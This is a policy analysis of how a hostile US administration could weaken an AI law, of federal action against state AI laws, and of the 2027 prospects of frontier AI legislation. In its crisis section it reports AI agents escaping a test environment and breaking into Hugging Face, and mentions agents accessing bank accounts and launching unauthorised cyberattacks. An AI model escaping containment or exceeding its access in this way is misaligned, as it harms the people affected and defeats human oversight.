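An administration that opposes an AI law can weaken it without repealing it. Officials can write the rules late or narrowly, keep the responsible office short of money and staff, or decline to bring cases. Congress has few ways to make an unwilling agency enforce a law well, so its best protection is to write duties that bind companies directly and to let people outside the administration enforce them.

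### Ways to weaken a law after it passes

#### Late or narrow rules

Most AI bills leave important details to an agency, which can miss its deadlines. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the Food and Drug Administration to finish several major rules by 2012. The FDA missed those deadlines, an advocacy group sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2013 that the agency had broken the law. Most of the final rules came out in 2015 and 2016. President Obama supported that law, so an administration that disliked a law could take even longer to carry it out.

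The FRONTIER Act is especially vulnerable to delays in licensing evaluators, because the largest developers would never have to hire one if the Commerce Department never licensed any.

Agencies can weaken a law even more by writing narrow rules, and overriding a veto does not prevent this. The Corporate Transparency Act, part of the defence bill that became law over Trump's veto in January 2021, required many small companies to tell the Treasury who really owns them. The Treasury once expected more than 32 million businesses to report, but in March 2025 it exempted all American companies. State attorneys general sued over the exemption in October 2026, according to the Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases*.

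The Commerce Department could similarly weaken the FRONTIER Act by raising its revenue and spending thresholds until they excluded a favoured company. Courts could block a rule that plainly contradicted the law, and since 2024 they have interpreted ambiguous statutes without deferring to the agency. But they would have less reason to block higher thresholds if Congress had expressly given the department power to change them.

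#### White House review

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews important rules before departments publish them. The review is supposed to take about 90 days, with limited extensions. In February 2011 the Labor Department submitted a proposed rule to protect workers from silica dust, which causes lung disease. The office did not finish reviewing it until August 2013.

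Trump extended this review to the independent commissions in February 2025. Another of his orders requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Neither order can override a statute, but each gives officials a reason to wait.

#### Withheld money and staff

The Commerce Department has already held back money that Congress provided. In 2021 Congress created a $42 billion programme to bring fast internet to places without it. About $20 billion was still on hold in June 2026, when lawmakers pressed the official in charge for a timetable, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

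A president can also let money expire. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, a month before the fiscal year ended. The request let him freeze the money until it was too late to spend. The Supreme Court allowed him to keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit continued. Trump could try the same tactic with the annual budget of an AI office.

#### Signing statements and non-enforcement

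A signing statement is a president's written comment on a bill, issued when signing it. It cannot change the law, but the president can use it to tell agencies which parts to treat as optional. When Trump signed the Russia sanctions law in 2017, he called some provisions "clearly unconstitutional" and promised to consider them as the preferences of Congress. The State Department then published required guidance several weeks late. In January 2018 it told Congress that it did not need to impose some of the sanctions yet because the threat alone was deterring arms purchases from Russia. It first imposed sanctions under that part of the law in September 2018. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act, Trump would most likely object to the limit on the president's emergency powers.

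The clearest recent case of non-enforcement also involves technology. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, even though both parties had voted for it by large margins. He extended the pause until a deal on new ownership closed in January 2026.

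In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. An advocacy group might force the Commerce Department to issue an overdue AI rule, but under this ruling it probably could not force the department to fine a developer that broke the rule.

#### Control of commissioners

Congress used to be able to limit a hostile president's control over how a law was carried out by giving the job to a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause. The Supreme Court mostly ended that option on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a reason. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency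 Removal Protections* (2026), concludes that the ruling almost certainly also removes protection from the heads of other commissions. One example is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which would probably handle any federal rules on the grid costs of data centres.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5 to 4 on the same day, it left Lisa Cook on the Fed's board while the litigation over her dismissal continues. The majority relied on the statute and on a national tradition of protecting central banking from politics, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI regulator could not rely on that tradition, so Democrats should assume that Trump could dismiss the head of any body they create to enforce AI rules.

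In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch also called for stricter limits on how much power Congress may give agencies. No majority has adopted that view, but it is another reason to put an AI law's main duties in the statute itself.

### CAISSI as a test case

CAISSI is the federal office most likely to receive new testing duties, and it has already had several of these problems. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test advanced models and develop safety guidance. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, and the office's work shifted towards national security risks, foreign AI systems and voluntary agreements with developers. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after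 Trump's order on terminology.

The office's emphasis changed when it was first renamed, but the second renaming seems to have been mostly a change of vocabulary. Leadership turnover in 2026 has been a much bigger problem than the name. In April the office hired a director and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of the parent institute has also been acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November.

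That report puts the office's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It calls the office "tiny" and mentions staff departures but gives no headcount. The office has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The White House has meanwhile taken more control of the office. In spring 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president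 could bring the office more attention and money. Both are possible, but outsiders can't tell which is happening because the office no longer publishes its results.

#### If a law required CAISSI to test models

Suppose a 2027 law required CAISSI to test every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and six companies each released four such models a year. If each test took five people two months, the 24 tests would keep 20 people busy all year. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost $5 million. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest the current budget could pay for basic testing only if the office dropped much of its other work. Computing time and outside specialists would cost extra.

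The specialists may be harder to find than the money, because AI companies pay them far more. Trahan similarly argues that oversight is "only as strong as the people and tools behind it".

The effect of a shortage would depend on the law's rule for late tests. If a company could release its model anyway after 60 days, an understaffed office would let models through without a proper test. If the company had to wait, the shortage would delay releases, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby for more staff. Officials could also punish a company by testing its models slowly. A reasonable compromise would let the company release its model after 60 days only with a signed assessment from an independent evaluator.

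The law could also require the office to send its results to Congress and the White House at the same time, and to publish a version without sensitive details. This would make it harder to hide a bad result, though a director whom Trump could dismiss might still understate it.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

The administration has been much more active in opposing state AI laws than in building its own testing office. Trump's order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), called state laws a costly patchwork and gave several agencies specific tasks.

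| Tool | What the order required | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force within 30 days | Joined one case, filed a statement in another |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce to publish it by 11 March 2026 | Absent from a late-November summary of federal actions |
| Broadband money | Commerce to bar states with listed laws from some funds, under a notice due by 11 March | Guidance came late, and some remains outstanding |
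| Other federal grants | Agencies to consider requiring states not to pass or enforce such laws | No deadline |
| Federal reporting standard | The Federal Communications Commission to consider one within 90 days of the list | Waits for the list |
| FTC policy statement | Explain by 11 March when federal law displaces state rules on AI output | Proposed on 1 July |

Agencies are often just slow, so delay is not always a sign of hostility. The administration was late with its own programme. The table's summary comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

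#### The Colorado case

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first move in court against a state AI law. The department's complaint rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. In Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the senior official Harmeet Dhillon accused such laws of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

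The case paused almost immediately, when the court approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general on 27 April (described in McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*). The attorney general promised not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI promised to hold off on that request until the state had finished its rules.

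Colorado's governor then signed a replacement law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement remained suspended while the state worked on its rules.

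The administration can fairly count this as a success, though the federal lawsuit was only one of the causes. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 after businesses and the governor objected.

#### The Minnesota case

Minnesota has done better so far. Its law bans tools that use AI to turn ordinary pictures of people into sexual images, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricts free speech. In a statement filed on 18 August, the Justice Department took no side on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

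The judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. xAI appealed the same day, but Minnesota can enforce the law for now. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling gives little indication of how strong the free-speech argument is.

Neither case concerns a frontier safety law like those in California, New York and Illinois. The Colorado complaint would be hard to adapt to those laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan does not require a developer to treat racial groups differently. The government would more likely argue that they compel speech or burden trade between states. The trade argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were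 in other states.

#### Funding conditions and agency statements

A funding condition can affect a state without a court first approving it. California's broadband funding is an example, although the dispute concerns internet rules, not AI. The state had until 1 November 2026 to accept $1.42 billion. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reported that accepting the money would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years.

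California accepted federal broadband (BEAD) funding but disputed the conditions, saying it still wanted to enforce its rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). The federal agency, the NTIA, rejected that position (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). A court may have to settle the dispute.

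The AI condition covers only the broadband money left over after states have paid for new connections. The agency postponed its guidance on that money in March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). It issued a policy notice around the start of September, but *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that state officials had mixed feelings about the notice and that no further guidance was expected soon. A state considering an AI law still cannot be sure what it would lose, which may discourage some legislators even if the condition turns out to be unlawful.

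The FTC's proposed statement is legally weaker. In it, the FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. That is slightly too broad, because a valid federal regulation can displace a conflicting state rule. But a policy statement is not a regulation and would not bind judges.

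#### State laws if Congress deadlocks

If Congress passes nothing, state AI laws will remain in force except where a court blocks them or a state repeals them or agrees not to enforce them. The order cannot displace these laws, so the administration would have to challenge them one at a time. After a year of effort, it has not yet won a ruling that a state AI law is invalid.

States have also kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more than when Trump issued the order. In October, a Connecticut law began requiring employers that announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI played a part.

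Political pressure may work better than lawsuits, especially in Republican states. The privacy lawyer David Stauss says in Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that the administration helped defeat bills in Utah and Florida. In a deadlock, the strictest rules will probably come from Democratic states, and the largest developers will mostly follow them nationwide.

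### Safeguards Congress can write into the law

Democrats can anticipate much of this resistance when they draft a bill.

| Problem | Possible safeguard | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Late rules | Duties that start on a fixed date even if no rule exists | Companies may not know exactly how to comply |
| Narrow rules | Exact definitions and no power to exempt companies | Congress has to update them as AI changes |
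| Little money | Fees from developers, or several years of funding at once | The administration can still spend slowly |
| Non-enforcement | Lawsuits by states and injured people | Court cases are slow |

#### Deadlines with consequences

If an agency misses an ordinary deadline, someone can sue, and a judge will usually set a new date. Congress found a better method in 1984, when it wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate the burial of hazardous waste. The law would automatically ban the burial of untreated waste if the agency missed its deadlines. This gave waste companies a strong reason to want the rules on time, and the agency largely met the schedule.

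An AI law could work the same way. It could, for example, require the largest developers to use an evaluator certified by California if Commerce had not licensed one within a year. An administration that wanted to protect those companies from evaluation would then gain nothing by delaying.

#### Lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs

The FRONTIER Act already lets participating state attorneys general seek fines. Trahan may go further, as her outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. California could then keep enforcing a stricter law even if the Commerce Department did nothing. Floor preemption is probably the strongest answer to agency resistance, but it would make Trump less likely to sign.

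Private lawsuits work better for imposing liability after accidents than for enforcing safety rules meant to prevent them. The Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people can sue in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm, even when Congress has given them a right to sue. A person whose hospital closed for a day after an AI agent broke into its network could probably meet that test. If a developer skipped an audit and nothing went wrong, almost no one could meet it.

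#### Funding conditions

Congress can also pressure officials directly through annual funding bills and the yearly defence bill. The defence act Trump signed in December 2025 withheld a quarter of War Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the department gave Congress unedited videos of military strikes on boats. Democrats could likewise withhold part of the Commerce Secretary's office budget until CAISSI resumed publishing its reports.

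This works best for a simple, visible task. Congress can check whether a report has arrived, but it can't easily tell how hard officials are investigating a company. Cutting the budget of an agency that does not want to enforce a law could even help it avoid the work.

#### Confirmation votes

Democrats can refuse to confirm a nominee who will not promise to issue AI rules on time. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, they would not have this leverage over the most important official, the new Under Secretary for AI Security, because the Commerce Secretary would fill that position without a Senate vote. The sponsors could fix this by adding one sentence that requires Senate confirmation.

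But Trump could leave the post empty and let an acting official run the office. Federal law generally limits acting service to 210 days, with more time while a nomination is pending. Administrations of both parties have found ways around that limit. A confirmed official can also break a promise or be fired for keeping it.

### Hearings, subpoenas and contempt

Congress can expose poor enforcement after a law passes. It can also investigate AI policy before then, and some inquiries have begun.

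| Subject | Status in December 2026 | Questions likely in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Democrats have opened an inquiry | Did political or industry pressure affect approvals? Why did Commerce reportedly pause a smuggling investigation? |
| CAISSI | Lawmakers asked about the missing reports in August | Who decides what it tests and publishes? |
| Department of War | Expected | Do its ties to AI developers influence what it buys? |
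| Cybersecurity agency | Expected | Has it set up the promised centre for sharing information on AI threats? |
| AI companies | Expected | How do they test models? Do they host Chinese ones? |

Most of these questions come from WilmerHale. The chip inquiry is the furthest along. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Richard Neal of Massachusetts began it while in the minority. From January, a Democratic chair can subpoena the same documents.

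Several committees will also take up these questions. The House Oversight Committee can investigate almost any agency, while the Energy and Commerce Committee covers technology companies and the FTC, according to Bracy. Pallone, who is in line to lead Energy and Commerce, says he wants to "rein in Big Tech". Washington law firms have started hiring to prepare their clients.

#### When a witness refuses

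If an official refuses to comply with a subpoena, the committee and then the full chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The chamber then sends the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington, who works for the Justice Department and therefore under Trump.

In July 2019 a Democratic House held Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and Attorney General William Barr in contempt for withholding documents about the census. Within days, the Justice Department declined to prosecute either of them. It would very probably also decline to prosecute an official who withheld documents about AI on Trump's instructions.

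The House can also ask a court to order compliance, but that can take years. It subpoenaed the former White House lawyer Don McGahn in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. In theory either chamber can arrest a witness itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

Companies are less able than officials to refuse Congress's demands for information. They cannot claim the president's right to keep some communications confidential, and federal law lets the Senate sue private witnesses without help from the Justice Department. The Senate did this in 2016 to the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site it was investigating over sex trafficking, and within months a court ordered him to hand over documents. An AI executive who defied Congress in 2027 could also face charges under the next administration, since prosecutors normally have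 five years to bring them. Democrats are therefore likely to learn more about AI safety from the companies than from the agencies.

Outside groups can also seek information. One watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Such lawsuits can produce useful documents, though agencies may withhold those that involve national security or internal deliberation.

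### The FTC investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

Trump's agencies have sometimes acted against AI companies. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation began that summer and that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

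The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it needed no new AI law for this investigation. Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models. The administration promotes self-policing, yet it is putting legal pressure on two of the companies that signed its accord.

One explanation is that the administration objects to new rules but not to punishing companies that mislead their customers. Another is that it likes powers it can use selectively. Anthropic had fought the Pentagon for much of the year, which makes retaliation plausible. But OpenAI is also a target, and its president is among Trump's largest donors, so retaliation cannot easily explain the whole investigation. The FTC has not announced any charges, and its choice of cases will be better evidence of the motive than its subpoenas are.

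The investigation suggests that enforcement of a new AI law under Trump could be uneven rather than absent. An agency might pursue one developer aggressively and leave another alone for the same conduct. Fixed penalties and published reasons for closing a case would make that harder. Congress can also ask about the cases an agency never opens. Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer quoted by Bracy, expects Democrats to examine not just what the FTC does about AI "but what it chooses not to do."

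## Estimating a bill's chance of becoming law

Forecasters disagree widely about AI legislation in 2027. Several expect Trump's opposition to stop it or hold it back, while one expects Congress to pass a strong bill within months. Much of the disagreement is due to forecasters having different bills in mind and differing on whether "pass" includes the president's signature.

### The published forecasts

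The more doubtful forecasts start from Trump's opposition. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, for NPR, McQue (2026) expected Democrats to face stiff opposition from an administration with a hands-off policy. In *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, for Fox Business, Revell (2026) thought closer scrutiny was likely but noted that Trump keeps his veto.

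| Source | Date in 2026 | Outcome predicted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revell, Fox Business | 4 November | More scrutiny of AI and data centres | Democratic gains, limited by the veto |
| Hashim, Transformer | 4 November | Congress passes a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027 | Large majorities, and Republicans who are freer to defy Trump |
| Claims Journal, carrying Reuters | 6 November | "Steep odds" for any AI legislation | Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules |
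| Ed Mills of Raymond James, in the same report | 6 November | A probability "much higher than people anticipate" | A crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition |
| Londono, Cato Institute | 13 November | An opening for a light-touch law | Any bill has to survive a veto |
| McQue, NPR | 16 November | Stiff opposition to new rules | The administration's hands-off policy |
| WilmerHale | 17 November | A "dramatic uptick" in state and federal legislative activity | AI is near the top of the new Congress's agenda |
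| Smith, Lawfare | 7 December | Possibly a federal standard, with the state patchwork surviving | Democrats will control both chambers |

None of these forecasters gives a percentage, so their forecasts are hard to compare and almost impossible to prove wrong. Mills's statement is the vaguest. If people anticipate a 5% chance, "much higher" could still mean 20%.

Two other commentaries are less relevant. Meadvin (2026), in *The next Congress could be more productive than you expect*, advises companies not to bet on gridlock in 2027, but writes about Congress in general. Loring and Ryan, of the law firm Jones Walker, analysed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in January 2026, when Republicans still expected to write any federal AI law.

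Pessimistic forecasts have recently been more accurate. In mid-September McDaniel correctly warned that the path to AI rules might not be quick. Later that month News From The States wrote, also correctly, that even dire warnings were unlikely to move Congress or Trump before the election. But both were writing about a Republican Congress whose leaders controlled the calendar, so their accuracy is weak evidence about 2027.

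Investors' reactions to the election also provide a rough forecast. Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after it, according to Smith. The prospect of federal rules was only one cause, and some of the fear concerned data centres. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria, which states and cities can impose without Congress, that could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. The analysts in Revell's report expected AI investment to stay robust in 2027, so they do not seem to have expected a federal law that would stop the industry from growing.

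A prediction market would produce a number, but the number would mean little unless the market's rules specified what kind of law counts. The annual defence bill already covers the Pentagon's use of AI, so some law about AI is close to certain in 2027. A better question would be whether a federal statute requiring outside audits of frontier developers will be in force by a fixed date.

### Why the forecasts differ

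#### Different bills

In June 2026, Roll Call described Democrats as divided between cooperation and compromise and sweeping regulation. The forecasters are divided in the same way. Hashim expects tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Democrats may even consider strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Londono has a much milder bill in mind. Either bill could be called "AI legislation", but Trump is far more likely to sign the milder one.

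The forecasts also cover different stages of lawmaking. WilmerHale predicts an uptick in legislative activity, which could happen even if every new bill died in committee. Hashim predicts that a strong bill "passes" in the first few months of 2027, but adds that the president's signature would still be needed and is not guaranteed. Reuters gives steep odds for legislation while Trump is in office. If Congress passed a strict bill in early 2027 and Trump vetoed it, the outcome would fit both Hashim's main prediction and Reuters'.

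#### Facts about Congress

Hashim argues that such large majorities leave Democrats with much less need to compromise, which is true in the House. In the Senate, they still need four Republican votes to end a filibuster and 11 to override a veto, and a bill that makes no concessions to Republicans has little chance of attracting 11.

Hashim's timing also looks too optimistic. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was introduced in January 2025, and Trump signed it about four months later, in May. It had almost no opponents in Congress, the president's wife campaigned for it, and the Senate had already passed an earlier version in the previous Congress. A bill requiring federal approval of frontier models would have none of these advantages. A short bill on incident reports could pass in the first few months of 2027, but it would be remarkable if the bill he describes passed that quickly.

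#### Trump's behaviour

The remaining disagreement is whether Trump's opposition is fixed. Reuters and McQue mostly treat it as a constraint. Hashim thinks the defeat could change his mind. Mills thinks support for a bill could become strong enough to overcome his opposition.

Vote counts can't settle in advance whether a bill will become law, and Trump's promises to veto everything and to make deals conflict. The two optimistic theories predict different early signs. If Hashim is right, the first should come from the White House, such as new advisers or softer statements about a particular bill, whereas if Mills is right, Republicans in Congress should move first, after an incident, and Trump should follow them.

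### The Democratic Congress of 2007

Democrats were in a similar position in January 2007. They had won both chambers in the 2006 election, and President George W. Bush, a Republican, had two years left in office. The House quickly passed six priority bills that month.

| House priority in January 2007 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | Law in May 2007, attached to a war-funding bill |
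| Carry out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations | Law in August 2007 |
| Cut interest on student loans | Law in September 2007, through reconciliation |
| End tax breaks for oil companies and fund clean energy | Law in December 2007, mostly without the tax changes |
| Expand federal funding of stem cell research | Bush vetoed the Senate's version in June 2007 |
| Let the government negotiate Medicare drug prices | Senate Republicans filibustered it in April 2007 |

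Four of the six became law in some form within a year. Bush vetoed the first war-funding bill that included the minimum wage increase because it set a timetable for withdrawing troops from Iraq. Three and a half weeks later, he signed a version that kept the increase and dropped the timetable. The energy law raised fuel-economy standards for cars. Bush accepted these binding rules on a major industry after Democrats dropped the parts of the bill he disliked most.

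This precedent is more encouraging than the record of ordinary bills, of which only a few in a hundred become law, but it does not imply a two-thirds chance for the FRONTIER Act. Six bills are a tiny sample, and House leaders picked them partly because they were popular. Bush had also signed or encouraged earlier action on several of the subjects, while Trump has built much of his AI policy on avoiding binding rules.

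The precedent does show that a bill benefits greatly from being on the leaders' short list of priorities. Schumer's list includes electricity costs. It is less clear that he or Jeffries will push for frontier safety with as much bargaining power as a war-funding bill gives them.

### How much pressure voters are applying

In her December article, *Voters want rules for AI*, Trahan treats the election as support for writing those rules. Hashim wants strong legislation and thinks it has become more likely, but he says this was not "the AI election". He thinks AI played a role but decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Smith also says AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

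Both views can be correct, because people can want something without voting on it. The evidence that they want it is fairly strong.

| Evidence | What people answered or voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos poll, 17–20 September | Have AI companies done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worried that they had not |
| The same poll | Would slowing AI development be good? | 55% said yes |
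| Reuters poll published in October | Do Trump's administration and Congress take AI's risks seriously enough, and should the government write new rules? | Most voters said no to the first and yes to the second |
| Alliance for Secure AI poll before the election | Do you want candidates who support AI safety? | 81% said yes |
| Local ballot measures in November | Limits on data centres | Voters chose limits in all but one of more than 40 cases, by Trahan's count |

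The questions in the table are paraphrases. Claims Journal reports the October result only as "most" voters, with no percentage, sample size or exact wording, so the majority could be 51% or 80%. Sampling error is probably a minor problem, since a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With a sample that size, 73% would be a clear majority and 55% a modest one.

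The larger problem is that none of these questions is about a particular law. Someone who wants to keep chatbots away from children and someone who wants the Commerce Secretary to suspend dangerous models would both say they favour new rules. A better poll would describe the audit requirement or the power to suspend models, present the argument that China might catch up, and then ask respondents for their opinion.

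Exit polls usually ask voters which issue mattered most to them. This question tests Hashim's claim more directly than one about support for regulation, but only if AI is among the answers. Even then, a voter worried about a data centre might choose "the economy" because their concern is their electricity bill.

The ballot measures are better evidence than the polls in one respect, since people voted on them. The morning after the election, Hashim, citing the news site Semafor, counted more than 30 that passed. Trahan's later count is higher, probably because more results had come in. But opponents of data centres tend to propose these measures where they expect to win, so the results don't represent the country as a whole. The measures also concern land, water and power rather than the safety of AI models.

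Candidates from both parties also campaigned on AI-related job losses, electricity bills and children's safety, according to WilmerHale. The FRONTIER Act deals with none of these. Trahan can fairly say that voters want AI rules, but her evidence is stronger for bills on household costs and children than for her own.

There are some exceptions. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for an independent agency with power to police AI developers, and some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches. These cases show that candidates could support strict rules and still win, but not that this support was the reason they won.

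Republican senators are still unlikely to lose their next election because they voted against a frontier safety bill. Given the polls, voting for it is also fairly safe. This leaves them unusually free to follow their own views, their party leaders or the president, which makes Trump's position more important.

### Whether a crisis would change the outcome

AI incidents have already pushed members of Congress to write bills. They have not yet persuaded either chamber to pass one.

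#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the AI Kill Switch Act as following that "unprecedented" incident. The FRONTIER Act came out on the same day, but its sponsors had started work on it before the breach. The Stop Rogue AI Act, Kennedy's failed attempt to fast-track his shutdown bill and the Super Intelligence accord followed in September. In October, according to Claims Journal, Lofgren and other Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend.

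The breach's effect is hard to separate from that of other causes, such as the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher in September. At most, the breach helped produce three bills, some letters and a voluntary agreement in about three months. This is fast for Congress, but no member had to take a recorded vote.

Lawmakers have remained under pressure to regulate AI. Alexis (2026), in *AI regulation push gains steam ahead of midterms*, described reports of AI agents accessing bank accounts as the latest in a string of developments pushing lawmakers to act. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) still cited unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models as a reason Democrats want rules.

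#### The November outages

The November outages disrupted far more people than the July breach, but investigators found no cyberattack, so the outages did very little to help sponsors argue for AI bills.

Democrats pressed for action in November 2026. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted to pass shutdown powers before the old Congress ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The election explains both efforts at least as well as the outages do. By 7 December, Congress had not passed a frontier safety law.

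#### What past crises needed

The accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 are a good example of Mills's theory. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, which prompted Congress to draft new rules. The House passed a fairly mild bill the following April, and a stronger one by the Democratic senator Paul Sarbanes cleared committee in June. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a fraud of almost $4 billion, which led the Senate to pass Sarbanes's bill by 97 to 0 within three weeks. Bush, who had preferred lighter rules, signed the final law on 30 July.

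Gun legislation shows that a terrible event may not be enough to get a bill passed. In April 2013, four months after a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a Senate proposal to expand background checks got 54 votes and failed. In 2022 Congress passed a narrower gun law about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. A small bipartisan group had settled on measures that 15 Republican senators could support.

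An AI crisis would therefore help a bill most if the harm was obvious, the cause was clearly an AI system, and the bill was bipartisan and ready. The July breach had a clear cause but probably affected few people outside the industry. Many more people were affected by the November outages, which had no established link to AI. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network on its own, both the harm and the cause would be clear. Sponsors who get a moderate bill through committee in the spring will be much better placed to use such a crisis than those who start drafting after it.

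A crisis could also reduce the chance of a law. Trump could respond with emergency powers or an executive order, then argue that Congress had nothing left to do. If the incident involved a Chinese model, he could cite it as a reason to develop AI faster. Mills is still probably right that a serious and clearly attributed incident would make legislation much more likely. The effect on a forecast for 2027 depends on how likely such an incident is, which Mills does not estimate.

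### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how to estimate the chance that a bill similar to the introduced FRONTIER Act becomes law by the end of 2027. They are not a forecast. The chance given for each stage assumes that the bill has survived the stage before it.

| Stage | Without a White House deal | With a White House deal |
|---|---|---|
| The House passes it | 90% | 90% |
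| The Senate ends debate and passes it | 40% | 90% |
| Both chambers agree on one text | 80% | 90% |
| Trump signs it or lets it become law, or Congress overrides him | 25% | 90% |
| All four | 7% | 66% |

Without a deal, the bill's estimated chance of becoming law is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.072, or about 7%. This is much lower than the chance of clearing any single stage because the bill must clear all four. With a deal, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%.

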